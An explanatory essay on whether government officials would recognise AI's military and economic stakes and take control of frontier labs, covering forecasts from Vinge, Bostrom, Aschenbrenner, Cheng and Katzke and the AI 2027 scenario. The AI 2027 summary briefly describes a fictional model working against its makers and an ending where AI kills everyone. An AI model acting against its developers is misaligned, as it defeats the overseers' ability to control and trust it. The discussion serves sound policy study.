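# Would government officials grasp AI's military and economic stakes, and would the state take control?

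## What the question asks: who decides, who builds, and what control means

Researchers who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about how governments would respond to it. Some expect presidents, ministers and generals to recognise advanced AI as a source of military and economic power and take it over, much as the US government took charge of atomic research in the Second World War. Others expect officials to notice late, misjudge what they see, or understand it well enough and still leave it with private companies. Still others doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to force the choice. The disagreement reflects a division of labour. The engineers and scientists who first learn what a new system can do mostly work for companies and cannot commit a state's money, laws or armed forces. Officials have that power, but they usually hear about the system later and second-hand.

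The difficulty is older than AI. C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist who had served as a government official, lectured on it at Harvard in 1960. BBC's *A Point of View* quotes his complaint that "the cardinal choices have to be made by a handful of men" who lack first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. The New Atlantis reproduces a longer passage, in which Snow adds that these men choose in secret, which presumably makes the problem worse by limiting whom they can ask.

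Most of the argument about AI concerns systems more capable than those now in use. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability in nearly all fields. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence" as its official name for all AI, so a US office with that phrase in its name may deal with ordinary software. The companies that train the most capable systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

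### Four steps that can come apart

Asking whether officials would "get it" combines several questions. Officials must first *notice* a technology, which only means hearing of it. They then *weigh* it, judging how much it matters. They may *act*, with money, rules, orders or diplomacy. They may also gain *control*, meaning that the state rather than the company makes the decisions about the technology.

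Suppose a lab tells a defence ministry that its newest model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. Once the minister reads the memo, the government has noticed. If an adviser files the model under "better antivirus software", the government has failed to weigh it. If the adviser instead compares it to a new class of weapon, but the finance ministry won't pay for a response and an election is eight weeks away, the government has weighed the model correctly and done nothing. Or the cabinet might act and require labs to report such models within thirty days. The lab files its report on time and releases the model anyway, because nobody in government has the power to stop it. A historian relying only on the minister's speeches might conclude that this last government understood the model and took charge.

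Scholars of war warnings use a similar sequence. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask when a warning gets foreign policy-makers to pay attention, change their attitudes and mobilise. Their book, *Warning about War* (2019), compares how three governments and three international organisations handled warnings about Rwanda, Darfur, Georgia and Ukraine. It disputes the usual explanation, that leaders lacked the will to listen, and puts more weight on the kind of conflict, the political setting and the relationship between the person warning and the person warned. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, places the failure later in the sequence, finding that even robust early warning systems rarely produce timely political action. Both findings concern wars abroad, and applying them to AI would require further evidence,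 but they are a reason not to assume that officials misunderstood a warning whenever they fail to act on it.

The steps can also happen out of order. A treasury might buy half of a frontier lab for the dividends before anyone at the defence ministry has considered AI's military stakes.

### Who decides in the United States, and how they hear

The relevant officials are the senior elected leaders, appointees, military officers and career civil servants whose decisions commit a state to a course of action on strategic technology. A technology is strategic if the state believes it can change the state's military or economic position relative to rivals. In the United States, these officials fall into roughly five groups.

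- The president and the White House staff set priorities and settle quarrels between departments.
- The defence secretary, the senior commanders and the heads of the intelligence agencies judge military uses, follow what rivals are doing and buy systems for classified work.
- The economic departments, chiefly Treasury and Commerce, deal with markets, trade and export controls.
- Congress writes the laws and votes the money.
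- Career staff in all of these places run the tests, draft the memos and stay on when the appointees leave.

These groups need not agree. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as quietly encouraging some oversight of AI, and the presidential adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as worried that new rules would slow the companies down. President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to reconcile them. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. One of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, runs the federal government's personnel office. Asking whether "the government" grasps AI is therefore a little misleading, because Treasury and the Pentagon may both grasp it and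 draw opposite conclusions, while a congressional committee may not grasp it. Policy can also depend heavily on one person. For eight months Wiles coordinated the many departments involved in AI policy, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap that staff changes then left.

These people get their technical knowledge second-hand. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the technical teams working directly with a model will be the first to know of a danger, and that somebody then has to tell those above them. That holds even inside the government-run project that the paper imagines. When the lab is private, the information also has to get from the company to the government. Executives may brief the White House themselves, or government testers may examine the model and report their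 findings. The main US testers work in a Commerce Department centre whose name now includes "Super Intelligence" (again in the sense of all AI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that they had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office as well. Intelligence analysts separately provide information about foreign systems. Officials also hear from outsiders, as they do about wars. King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019) lists diplomats, country desk officers and intelligence analysts as insiders, and foreign correspondents and charity staff as outsiders.

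Governments can speed this up. Since 1959 the US has had an alert system called CRITIC for urgent threats to national security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a declassified history in which the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to under one hour in the system's first year. According to a 1979 account, any official could then write an alert, but only the National Security Agency could send it, and it took priority over less urgent messages. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar system for dangerous AI capabilities. It would help officials notice these capabilities, but it's less clear whether it would help them judge how much they matter, because a report that a model has passed some threshold in a biology test means little to a reader who doesn't know what the test measures. Companies have also had a lot of freedom to choose what to test for.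 President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the largest models share their safety-test results, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes, it never required them to run particular tests.

### What is supposed to be at stake

The military claims concern hacking, intelligence, weapons development and command. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can would help attackers break into networks and defenders fix the flaws. Intelligence agencies collect more messages and images than their analysts can review, and AI can review them. AI that does scientific work could speed up the development of weapons, including biological ones. A headquarters that uses AI to turn sensor reports into orders within seconds has an advantage over one that needs an hour, provided the orders are good.

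The economic claim is that AI will do skilled work now done by programmers, lawyers, accountants and engineers, with large effects on output, wages and tax revenue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares the arrival of AI that beats people at most cognitive tasks to the Industrial Revolution. Barnett and Scher wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

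Automating research, especially AI research, has both military and economic stakes. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) defines a threshold called AIR-10, which an AI system reaches when it makes leading teams ten times faster at finding better algorithms and designs for AI. In principle, a test could randomly assign research teams to work either ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 or one week with the candidate system, then have judges who don't know which is which compare the results. The strategic worry is that if one country's researchers worked at ten times the ordinary pace for a year while a rival's worked at the ordinary pace, the first country would gain nine years of ordinary progress on its rival.

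That calculation assumes a lot. AIR-10 covers ideas about algorithms but not chip design or the engineering of large training runs, so a tenfold gain on the measure need not mean a tenfold gain in overall AI progress. A lead in AI also does not become a lead in submarines or steel without factories. Anderson-Samways and Delaney find it very plausible that automated research would quickly produce strongly superhuman AI, but they report that expert opinion is mixed on whether and how soon this would happen. So a minister who puts the stakes lower than a frontier lab does may have missed the argument, or may have followed it closely and sided with the experts who reject it.

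### A ladder of state control

"Taking control" covers anything from asking for information to buying the company. The rungs below run roughly from least to most.

| Rung | What the state does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects information on training runs, computing clusters and incidents | Everything apart from what it must disclose |
| Voluntary commitments | Obtains promises that no law enforces | Whether to keep them |
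| Testing before release | Examines a model before the public can use it | Whether to release it afterwards |
| Power to block release | Can delay, restrict or forbid a release | What to train, and how |
| Contracting | Pays a company to build or supply AI for government work | Whether to sign, and what to sell to others |
| Government-led project | Decides when training starts and stops, and acquires the finished model | Day-to-day technical choices, if a company does the work |
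| Nationalization | Takes ownership of the company or its project | Only what the new owner delegates |

Weaker forms of state control can look firmer than they are. In December 2026, six companies agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. But Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

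Distinguishing a government-led project from heavy regulation requires a strict test, and Anderson-Samways and Delaney supply one. The government must have the authority to start and stop training, and it must also obtain the model and be free to use it as it likes. They give two cases that fall short. In one, the White House gets a daily report on a company's training run and could halt it for safety reasons, but the president lets it proceed and the company deploys the model without the government ever acquiring it. In the other, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain military abilities, but officials have no part in the training. Combining the two arrangements could qualify, even if a private company did all the technical work.

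Ownership, then, is a poor guide to who decides. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests looking instead at who holds the model, who may use it and who can approve its release. It expects Washington to seek visibility into the labs' work first, then set conditions on training and release, then absorb labs into defence and intelligence work. Outright seizure would be a serious option only if those stages failed or a crisis intervened. This kind of growing state control over labs that remain privately owned, through contracts, security rules, export controls and pressure, is usually called soft nationalization. The Defense Production Act of 1950 shows how far it might go. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that, on a literal reading, the president could compel companies to accept government contracts and could direct the supply of computing power, which might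 amount to a ban on frontier training outside a government project. Lawyers disagree about whether that would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a free-market think tank's case against state control, uses "soft" nationalization differently, to mean equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Such a stake might give the state only dividends, or it might also include a veto. R Street notes that the Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

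### Danger and advantage

An official can understand that AI is dangerous without seeing its uses, and can at least as easily see its uses without understanding the danger. Cold Takes' *How to make the best of the most important century?*, by Holden Karnofsky, separates a "caution" frame, in which the worst outcomes come from building powerful AI too fast or too recklessly, from a "competition" frame, in which what matters is which government or company builds it first. The caution frame suggests tests, delays and perhaps an agreement with rivals, while the competition frame suggests more computing power, fewer delays and keeping rivals out.

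How an official responds to warnings about AI depends largely on which danger they have in mind. If they fear that terrorists or a hostile state will misuse AI, building it first and guarding it closely looks sensible, so the warning encourages a race. Winning that race doesn't help if the danger is that the builders themselves will lose control of the system. Barnett and Scher rate a US government race to build advanced AI as low in risk from misuse but high in risk of war and of loss of control. They would prefer an international halt, which would also require a great deal of state power. The Cairo Review adds that when American labs say their systems could be catastrophic, they strengthen the case for denying China those systems and give Beijing more reason to regard the labs as part of a US national-security project.

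Wanting an advantage in AI doesn't determine whether officials would take control either. They might seize the labs to speed them up, or leave them alone for the same reason. R Street favors leaving them alone, arguing that government direction would weaken the private competition that gave the United States its lead. Kupor told Curi that "we need to win" and, in the same interview, warned against setting fixed rules while knowledge is still changing.

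Both readings can start from the same capability. In 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of what attackers could do with it. According to The Cairo Review, there were reports by early June that the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

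## What AI researchers predicted governments would do

According to The Cairo Review, until 2026 the idea that a government might take over an AI lab came up mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios. The public predictions therefore come from a small group of writers. Nearly all of them expected AI to become enormously powerful, but they disagreed about what governments would do.

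### Vinge and Bostrom

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that intelligence greater than human would arrive within thirty years. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological Singularity* that progress toward it would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it.

Vinge's reason was competition. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else makes the advance first. He thought safety rules would fail for the same reason. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would choose the more capable and more dangerous version.

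Vinge accepted that officials might notice the technology and weigh it correctly, but denied that this would keep anyone from building it. He left open who would be in charge, and his argument applies equally to a private company and to a state that runs its own project because it fears a rival's. He also expected the decisive step to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who took it, which would leave officials very little time to act. His argument fails if rivals can agree to give up an advantage together. If the main powers all kept to a ban on some militarily valuable kind of AI, and could verify that the others did too, that would be strong evidence against it.

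Twenty-one years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was less sure that governments would understand the stakes. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost everyone thought superintelligence was remote. He expected this to change if prestigious scientists came to believe that it was close. The agencies would then probably start monitoring the researchers, and a project that made enough progress could be "promptly nationalized". If political leaders also became convinced of the danger, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work.

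In *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Carrigan (2023) quotes this passage at length and finds it politically naive, partly because it assumes that technology firms aren't already tied to the national security system. If Carrigan is right, there may never be a clear moment when the state takes over from outside.

Bostrom also argued that an agency that only wants to follow the leader can watch the few best-funded projects, but one that wants to prevent all the work has to find every small group capable of contributing. He thought AI would be harder to track than research that needs expensive equipment, since it required only a personal computer. By that reasoning, a shift to giant data centres would make the leading project easier to find. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter for an online reading group, notes that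 officials might also miss what was happening because firms and academics with political motives might fight any suggestion that their research was dangerous. Larks, a commenter on the summary, pointed out that if seizing the most successful projects is easier than banning every project, as Bostrom believed, a worried government would find it easier to join the race than to end it.

Almost every step in Bostrom's sequence depends on what eminent scientists believe. If many of them warned that superintelligence was near and the agencies carried on as before, the sequence would look wrong. But that would be hard to confirm from outside because, as Bostrom recognised, an agency might only pretend to lack interest. If a government nationalized a lab for some ordinary military purpose while most scientists still thought superintelligence was decades away, that would be clearer evidence against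 the sequence.

Grace's summary also includes a dissent by Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend). Christiano doubted that a small group could outpace the rest of the world. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, making it equivalent to about $10 trillion of ordinary effort, which is still a modest share of world output. A 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take other people's without serious repercussions. He would also have been "quite surprised" if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. This assumes that progress is gradual enough to give warning, and Christiano accepted that a sudden, unexpected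 jump would change that expectation.

By the early 2020s, several companies openly said they were trying to build AGI, and some people who worried about AI were puzzled that governments didn't seem to mind. One explanation was that officials took such statements for marketing. Technology companies also had serious plans to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and make fusion power almost free, and a minister had no obvious reason to treat AGI differently.

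### Aschenbrenner's government project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at a frontier lab, made the best-known forecast of state control in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*. It has a definite sequence and unusually definite dates:

1. AI improves through a couple more leaps as large as those of 2023. Around 2025 or 2026 it brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving. By 2027 or 2028 AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work on a large scale.
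2. Along the way come the first really frightening demonstrations. A model might help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, or hack into critical systems by itself.
3. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close and that superintelligence will follow soon after.
4. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre. People in the Pentagon and Congress ask whether the country needs an AGI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.
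5. By 2027 or 2028, perhaps as early as late 2026, the project is under way. The labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner expected officials to respond to AI as they had to Covid, late and crudely but on an enormous scale. In late February 2020 the virus was already spreading exponentially, but almost nobody in authority took it seriously, and the mayor of New York was encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected officials to be indifferent to AI until they suddenly changed course, so he wouldn't regard several years of indifference as evidence against his forecast.

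The Covid analogy is better evidence that governments would act on AI than that they would take control of it. In 2020 the US government spent heavily and state governments closed businesses, but the companies that developed the vaccines remained private. Anyone could also count Covid deaths and hospital admissions each day, whereas an AI lab may know about a dangerous capability for months before outsiders see any sign of it.

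Aschenbrenner thought the project would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or be a joint venture of labs, cloud computing companies and government. He considered these more likely than a literal nationalization with lab researchers on the military payroll, though he allowed that this might happen. He pointed out that a partnership of either kind would give private companies a much larger role than they usually have with weapons of mass destruction. Companies make components for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one.

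Aschenbrenner's central reason for expecting Washington to take control is military. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that armed forces without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years, even if AI produced no godlike inventions. He concludes that officials would not leave such power under a CEO's sole command. They would also find that a private company can't protect its models from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies. He thinks the discovery that China had infiltrated the labs is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger, because every senator would suddenly have a strong opinion.

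Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive, but much of the essay explains why the country would *need* a government project. Governments often fail to do what they need to do, as he says of the early months of Covid. His prediction therefore assumes that officials who finally see the danger will conclude that only a central project can deal with it. They might instead prefer export controls, a security rule for labs or a treaty.

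Aschenbrenner's general forecast is also hard to refute. Situational Awareness leaves open only when the government will step in, so a missed date would count against the timetable but not the main claim. The forecast is loose about what counts as a government project, because a defence contract might qualify. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's stricter test for a government-led project would help. If AI were plainly decisive in war, scientists and officials agreed that it was, and still no project met the test, Aschenbrenner's main claim would be wrong.

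### AI as something like electricity

Some critics accepted almost all of the forecast, agreeing that investment would keep growing, that it would produce AGI and that every modern military would need AGI. But they denied that this implied a Manhattan Project, because the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted one for electricity. Electricity spread quickly and gave its users a huge advantage, and every tank and missile depends on it at some stage. Yet private companies developed most of it, and armed forces buy it like other customers. Much the same is true of steel, explosives and computing.

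The critics argue that a state can protect a weapon without controlling everything that goes into it. A rival with the jet engines and electricity needed for a B-2 bomber still can't build one without the blueprints and the engineers. The government can leave the early steps of production open and guard the last few. Nuclear weapons are a poor guide to other military technology because the state oversees an unusually large part of their supply chain.

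People who doubted that the state would take control of AI found support in Aschenbrenner's own account of how models improve. He wrote that a model is "hobbled" until somebody gives it tools, instructions and background knowledge. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% unaided and between 14% and 23% inside an agent system called Devin. If that also holds for military work, the sensitive parts are the planning data, the targeting software and the agencies' own files. Governments already know how to keep those secret, and they could buy the general model from a company.

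A small company can build a tool like Devin fairly cheaply in months, but training the model behind it is expensive. Someone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, gets the result of that training without paying for the computing power. This is a good argument that weights are more like enriched uranium than electricity, and that officials who care about China would have to get involved in at least the labs' security. It is less clear whether that would lead to a merged national project. Government involvement could stop at guards, background checks and better-protected data centres.

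The disagreement is largely about what kind of technology AGI will be. Governments will want to deny everyone else access if one model can plan a campaign, write the attack software and run the drones with little added to it. They have less reason to if AGI is an ingredient in thousands of different products. If a government restricted the general models themselves but left specialised military software to ordinary secrecy rules, that would be evidence against the electricity view.

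Others thought governments might want control and fail to get it. The first AI powerful enough to alarm them might arrive only after the methods, chips and almost equally capable models had spread widely. Shutting down or seizing the leading lab would then gain them perhaps a year. If AI instead started doing many ordinary jobs long before it could do AI research, the economic shock would give officials several years' warning, which they could use to bring large stocks of computing power under control.

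### Soft nationalization

Two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (August 2024) predicted a more gradual increase in government control. It starts from premises Aschenbrenner would mostly accept: private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and the US government puts a very high priority on staying ahead militarily and technologically. Cheng and Katzke infer that Washington will tighten its control over the labs as security worries grow, and that it won't slow American AI development unless rivals such as China agree to do the same.

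Cheng and Katzke disagree with Aschenbrenner about the form that control would take. They describe thirteen sets of policy levers, including rules on who may work at a lab, limits on which customers it may serve, secrecy for research, government seats in management and the purchase of shares. They expect officials to use whichever levers seem sufficient at the time and add more if those fail, with full nationalization as a last resort.

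Some of their reasons are practical. The parent companies of several leading labs were each worth more than $1 trillion, and the labs were closely tied to their parents' other businesses. Nvidia, which then had about 80% of the market for AI chips, was worth $3 trillion, and it's hard to see how the government could have bought it. Other reasons are ideological, since American policymakers have generally favoured private competition since the 1980s, and many credit it with the country's lead in AI.

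Three invented scenarios show how the response might vary. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure hundreds of top researchers away from American labs with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars. In the second, set in 2029, US intelligence finds that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government brings the labs much closer to the defence industry. In the third, set in 2035, a biotechnology start-up discovers that its AI can design extraordinarily lethal viruses, and the government buys the company and bans similar private research. Cheng and Katzke therefore expect nationalization in some circumstances, at least when a small firm has a single product that is too dangerous to leave in private hands.

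Akash, a commenter on the post, objected that the practical obstacles matter only while officials regard AI as a fairly normal technology. A government that was very worried about superintelligence would get around the legal and financial ones, and the result would be full nationalization or something indistinguishable from it. A reply defending the post argued that Washington probably wants control only over certain uses, such as hacking and weapons, and can get it without owning the labs. It added that policymakers would need several years to become as worried as AI researchers already were, and would try many of the smaller levers in the meantime.

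The forecast is weakest in assuming that official worry will rise slowly and that partial measures will satisfy it. It would be contradicted if a government suddenly moved from light regulation to public ownership of a major lab, loosened its control over the labs after coming to see AI as vital to national security, or slowed its own companies without a deal with China. The labels exaggerate Cheng and Katzke's disagreement with Aschenbrenner, since both sides allow for contracts and private ownership. He expects one merged effort, while they expect separate labs under increasingly heavy supervision.

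### Certainty in both directions

As of March 2025, alignment researchers still disagreed about whether governments would intervene in time to matter. In informal conversations, some were certain that governments would, and others were equally certain that they wouldn't. We can't infer from such conversations how many researchers held each view, but they suggest that knowing a great deal about AI doesn't settle the question.

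Old assumptions about how fast AI would advance may explain part of the split. A commenter on *Soft Nationalization* suggested that the alignment community had long assumed humanity wouldn't pay attention, which made sense when its members expected AI to go from unimpressive to overwhelming almost overnight. If the change takes even a few years, officials have time to notice it.

On an intermediate view, governments will want control once they believe in AGI, but it's uncertain whether they'll believe in it early enough. National security staff might believe in it before elected politicians do, because their job is to watch for shifts in power. A government could start very quietly, by sending a couple of officials to each lab to ask to be kept informed. A company that knows how broad the laws on exporting military technology are would probably cooperate. Governments have had mixed success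 controlling earlier technologies. They slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and missile technology somewhat, but they failed to contain cryptography.

This position would be hard to defend if officials clearly believed that AGI was coming and made no effort to control it. It is consistent with officials trying too late.

### The government as partner in AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They tried to predict events accurately, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

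The US government in the story never makes one decision to take over. It tightens its hold each time it learns something alarming.

| Date in the story | What officials learn | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | OpenBrain's AI is useful for cyber operations, data analysis and research | The Defense Department expands its contracts, but procurement rules slow it down |
| February 2027 | A new model hacks almost as well as the best people and can run as thousands of copies | The president decides against nationalization for now and adds security terms to the contract |
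| Later that month | China has stolen the model | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | AGI is probably imminent | The contract requires security clearances for people who work on the models |
| August 2027 | AI systems now dominate AI research | The White House plans to seize trailing companies' data centres for OpenBrain if America's lead shrinks |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that the newest model may be working against its makers | Government and company representatives form a joint Oversight Committee |

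By February, AI has risen from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities, and a staffer has written a memo with options up to full nationalization. The president's advisers, who are technology executives, say that taking over would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." The president has noticed the technology and weighed it reasonably well, but chooses a limited response because of these advisers. In October, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest.

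Scott Alexander, a co-author, describes the result in *Introducing AI 2027* as something like the relationship with a defence contractor. China's leader takes a more direct route and starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, and the country's best researchers gradually merge into a single group around its leading company.

AI 2027 has two endings. If OpenBrain keeps racing, the US government spreads the company's AI through the armed forces and the bureaucracy, and the AI eventually kills everyone. If OpenBrain slows down, the government goes further and combines the country's leading AI projects, and a committee of company leaders and officials ends up in control of a superintelligence. In a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, the president does this by using the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing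 power to OpenBrain. Gyges reads the story as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, in which the state eliminates the leader's competitors. The word "control" can mislead here, because a government can use its strongest legal powers on an industry and leave one company more powerful than before.

Kokotajlo has since worked on another scenario, which shouldn't be read as the same kind of forecast. He told Lawfare that it is deliberately optimistic about the government and assumes that officials do what its authors recommend.

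The government's behavior in *AI 2027* depends on two assumptions. The first is that China is never more than a few months behind, so officials who come to fear the technology still conclude that they can't risk stopping it. The second is that OpenBrain, the scenario's leading AI company, keeps the White House informed because it sees the executive branch as the only body able to shut it down. The forecast would be much less plausible if a lab hid a decisive capability from the government, or if officials saw one and left the contract unchanged. It would also be contradicted if the White House stopped the leading project while a Chinese rival was close behind.

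## Theories of how officials judge a new technology

Aschenbrenner forecasts a sudden change of course, and Cheng and Katzke forecast a gradual tightening, but neither forecast contains much of a theory about how officials decide. Political scientists have several such theories, developed mostly to explain wars, weapons programmes and ordinary domestic policy, so using them to predict what happens with AI goes beyond the original evidence.

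### Why attention comes in bursts

Officials always have more problems than they can handle. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, explained in a 1984 book how a few of those problems get onto the agenda. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, describe his account as three streams that run largely separately. In the first, problems compete for attention. In the second, specialists inside and outside government work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The third is politics, meaning elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. Occasionally the three come together in a short-lived "policy window", and people who have spent years promoting an idea use it to present their idea as a solution to a problem that has officials' attention.

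A policy proposal may therefore predate the problem it is used to solve. Suppose an AI system shuts down a major port a week after a presidential election. A senator with a finished licensing bill can present it as the answer, and so can a general with plans for a secure government lab or a lobbyist who wants subsidies for chip factories. On Kingdon's account, whoever has a workable draft and access to the new president is likely to prevail, even if the draft has little to do with ports. We could infer little about what individual officials had believed from years of inaction beforehand.

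Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, applied Kingdon's framework to 63 AI strategy documents that the US government published between 2016 and 2020. The events and statistics cited as reasons to act were overwhelmingly about economic benefits and foreign competition. Ethics came up often but seldom led to specific proposals, and when it did, the reasoning was sometimes commercial, such as making AI trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. Schiff suggests that concerns with an apparent technical fix, such as privacy, get into policy more easily than concerns like inequality, which challenge the goals of innovation policy. If so, officials should find it easier to act on competition with China than on the danger of losing control of an AI system, which has no proven fix. But these public documents predate the current generation of AI, and officials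 may reason differently in classified meetings.

Kingdon's framework can't predict when a window will open or which shock will open it, and it's loose enough to fit almost any outcome afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues cite a complaint that researchers use its terms without agreeing on what they mean. They also find that nearly two-thirds of recent applications concern health, governance or the environment. Decisions about secret weapons involve fewer people than decisions in those fields, and much less public opinion. *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process* (Hemesath, 2025) adds that the framework deals with people who read the same facts differently and neglects cases in which the facts are highly uncertain. AI presents both difficulties. Ministers may disagree about whether a model that writes malware is a matter for the police or the army, and nobody may know what next year's model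 will be able to do.

### What leaders trust and what agencies count

Kingdon explains why officials who believe in a danger may do nothing about it, while Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) focuses more on why they might not believe in it. Jervis argued that people fit new information to the beliefs they already hold. This is reasonable, because nobody could interpret a confusing report without some prior beliefs, but it lets an official explain away each piece of evidence separately. A minister who thinks AI companies exaggerate to raise money will dismiss a lab's warning as more fundraising and attribute a high test score to a test that overstates the model's ability.

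Jervis also thought that contrary evidence changes minds more when it arrives all at once. AI progress is mostly gradual, with a somewhat better model every few months. If Jervis is right, one frightening demonstration may persuade officials more than twenty modest improvements, even if the improvements add up to a larger advance.

Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) examines which evidence officials find credible. It compares how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's intentions in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under Carter and then under Reagan. The study draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, including an opponent's tone of voice and mood in private meetings. The agencies relied on counts of weapons and troops, which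 they had years of practice in collecting. These findings differ from the reasonable expectation that both groups would watch for actions with serious consequences, such as an invasion or a binding treaty, because words are easy to fake.

For AI, this suggests that a president who has watched a model break into a network, or spent an evening with a lab's chief executive, will trust that experience over a table of test results. Leaders often ignore their own experts' evaluations, according to Debenedetti's (2016) *Q&A*, an interview with Yarhi-Milo. Experts may also defer to the leader. Stansfield Turner, who ran US intelligence under Carter, recalled thinking that Carter perhaps understood the Soviet leader better because Carter had met him and Turner hadn't. Someone who tests AI models for the Commerce Department could easily feel the same about a president who dines with the people who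 build them. Those dinners won't necessarily make the president more worried, since a confident executive can be reassuring.

Intelligence agencies would probably miss advances in training methods. Their analysts already know how to count factories and missiles, and chips and data centres are similar. But a better training method may need no new building, so an agency could track China's data centres very well and still miss the most important advance of the year.

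Yarhi-Milo studied judgements about foreign leaders, whom a president can assess in person, unlike software. The study also doesn't try to establish who judged correctly, so it gives no reason to think that agencies would understand AI better than presidents. Yarhi-Milo concedes that the theory can't predict when someone will change their mind, only who is more likely to, and this is its most serious limit for forecasting. Events that are both costly and vivid are the most likely to change minds. One such event, the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, transformed Carter's view of Moscow, but Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, interpreted it to fit what he already thought. This is reason to doubt that a single warning shot, a visible incident that changes what decision-makers believe about a danger, would convince a whole government.

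### How agencies fit a technology to their own work

Even a president convinced of AI's importance has to act through departments. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, argued against treating a government as a single mind. Allison held that agencies follow routines and that policy emerges from bargaining among people who each see the problem from their own office. In such a government, the Commerce Department will respond to AI with export licences, the Pentagon will write a contract, and the intelligence agencies will ask what they can collect with it. Each response may be sensible, but together they can produce a policy that nobody chose, in which several agencies have some influence over a lab and none of them can stop a training run.

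Officials can fail to act even when they understand a technology. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, point out that by the late 1980s the Pentagon recognised how much its weapons depended on software, but bureaucratic obstacles still kept it from standardising its programming languages.

Officials' jobs don't determine their opinions, though. Knowing only that Bessent was at the Treasury and Michael at the Pentagon, few people would have guessed that Bessent would be friendlier to AI oversight. Allison's account also explains less when a president overrules everybody.

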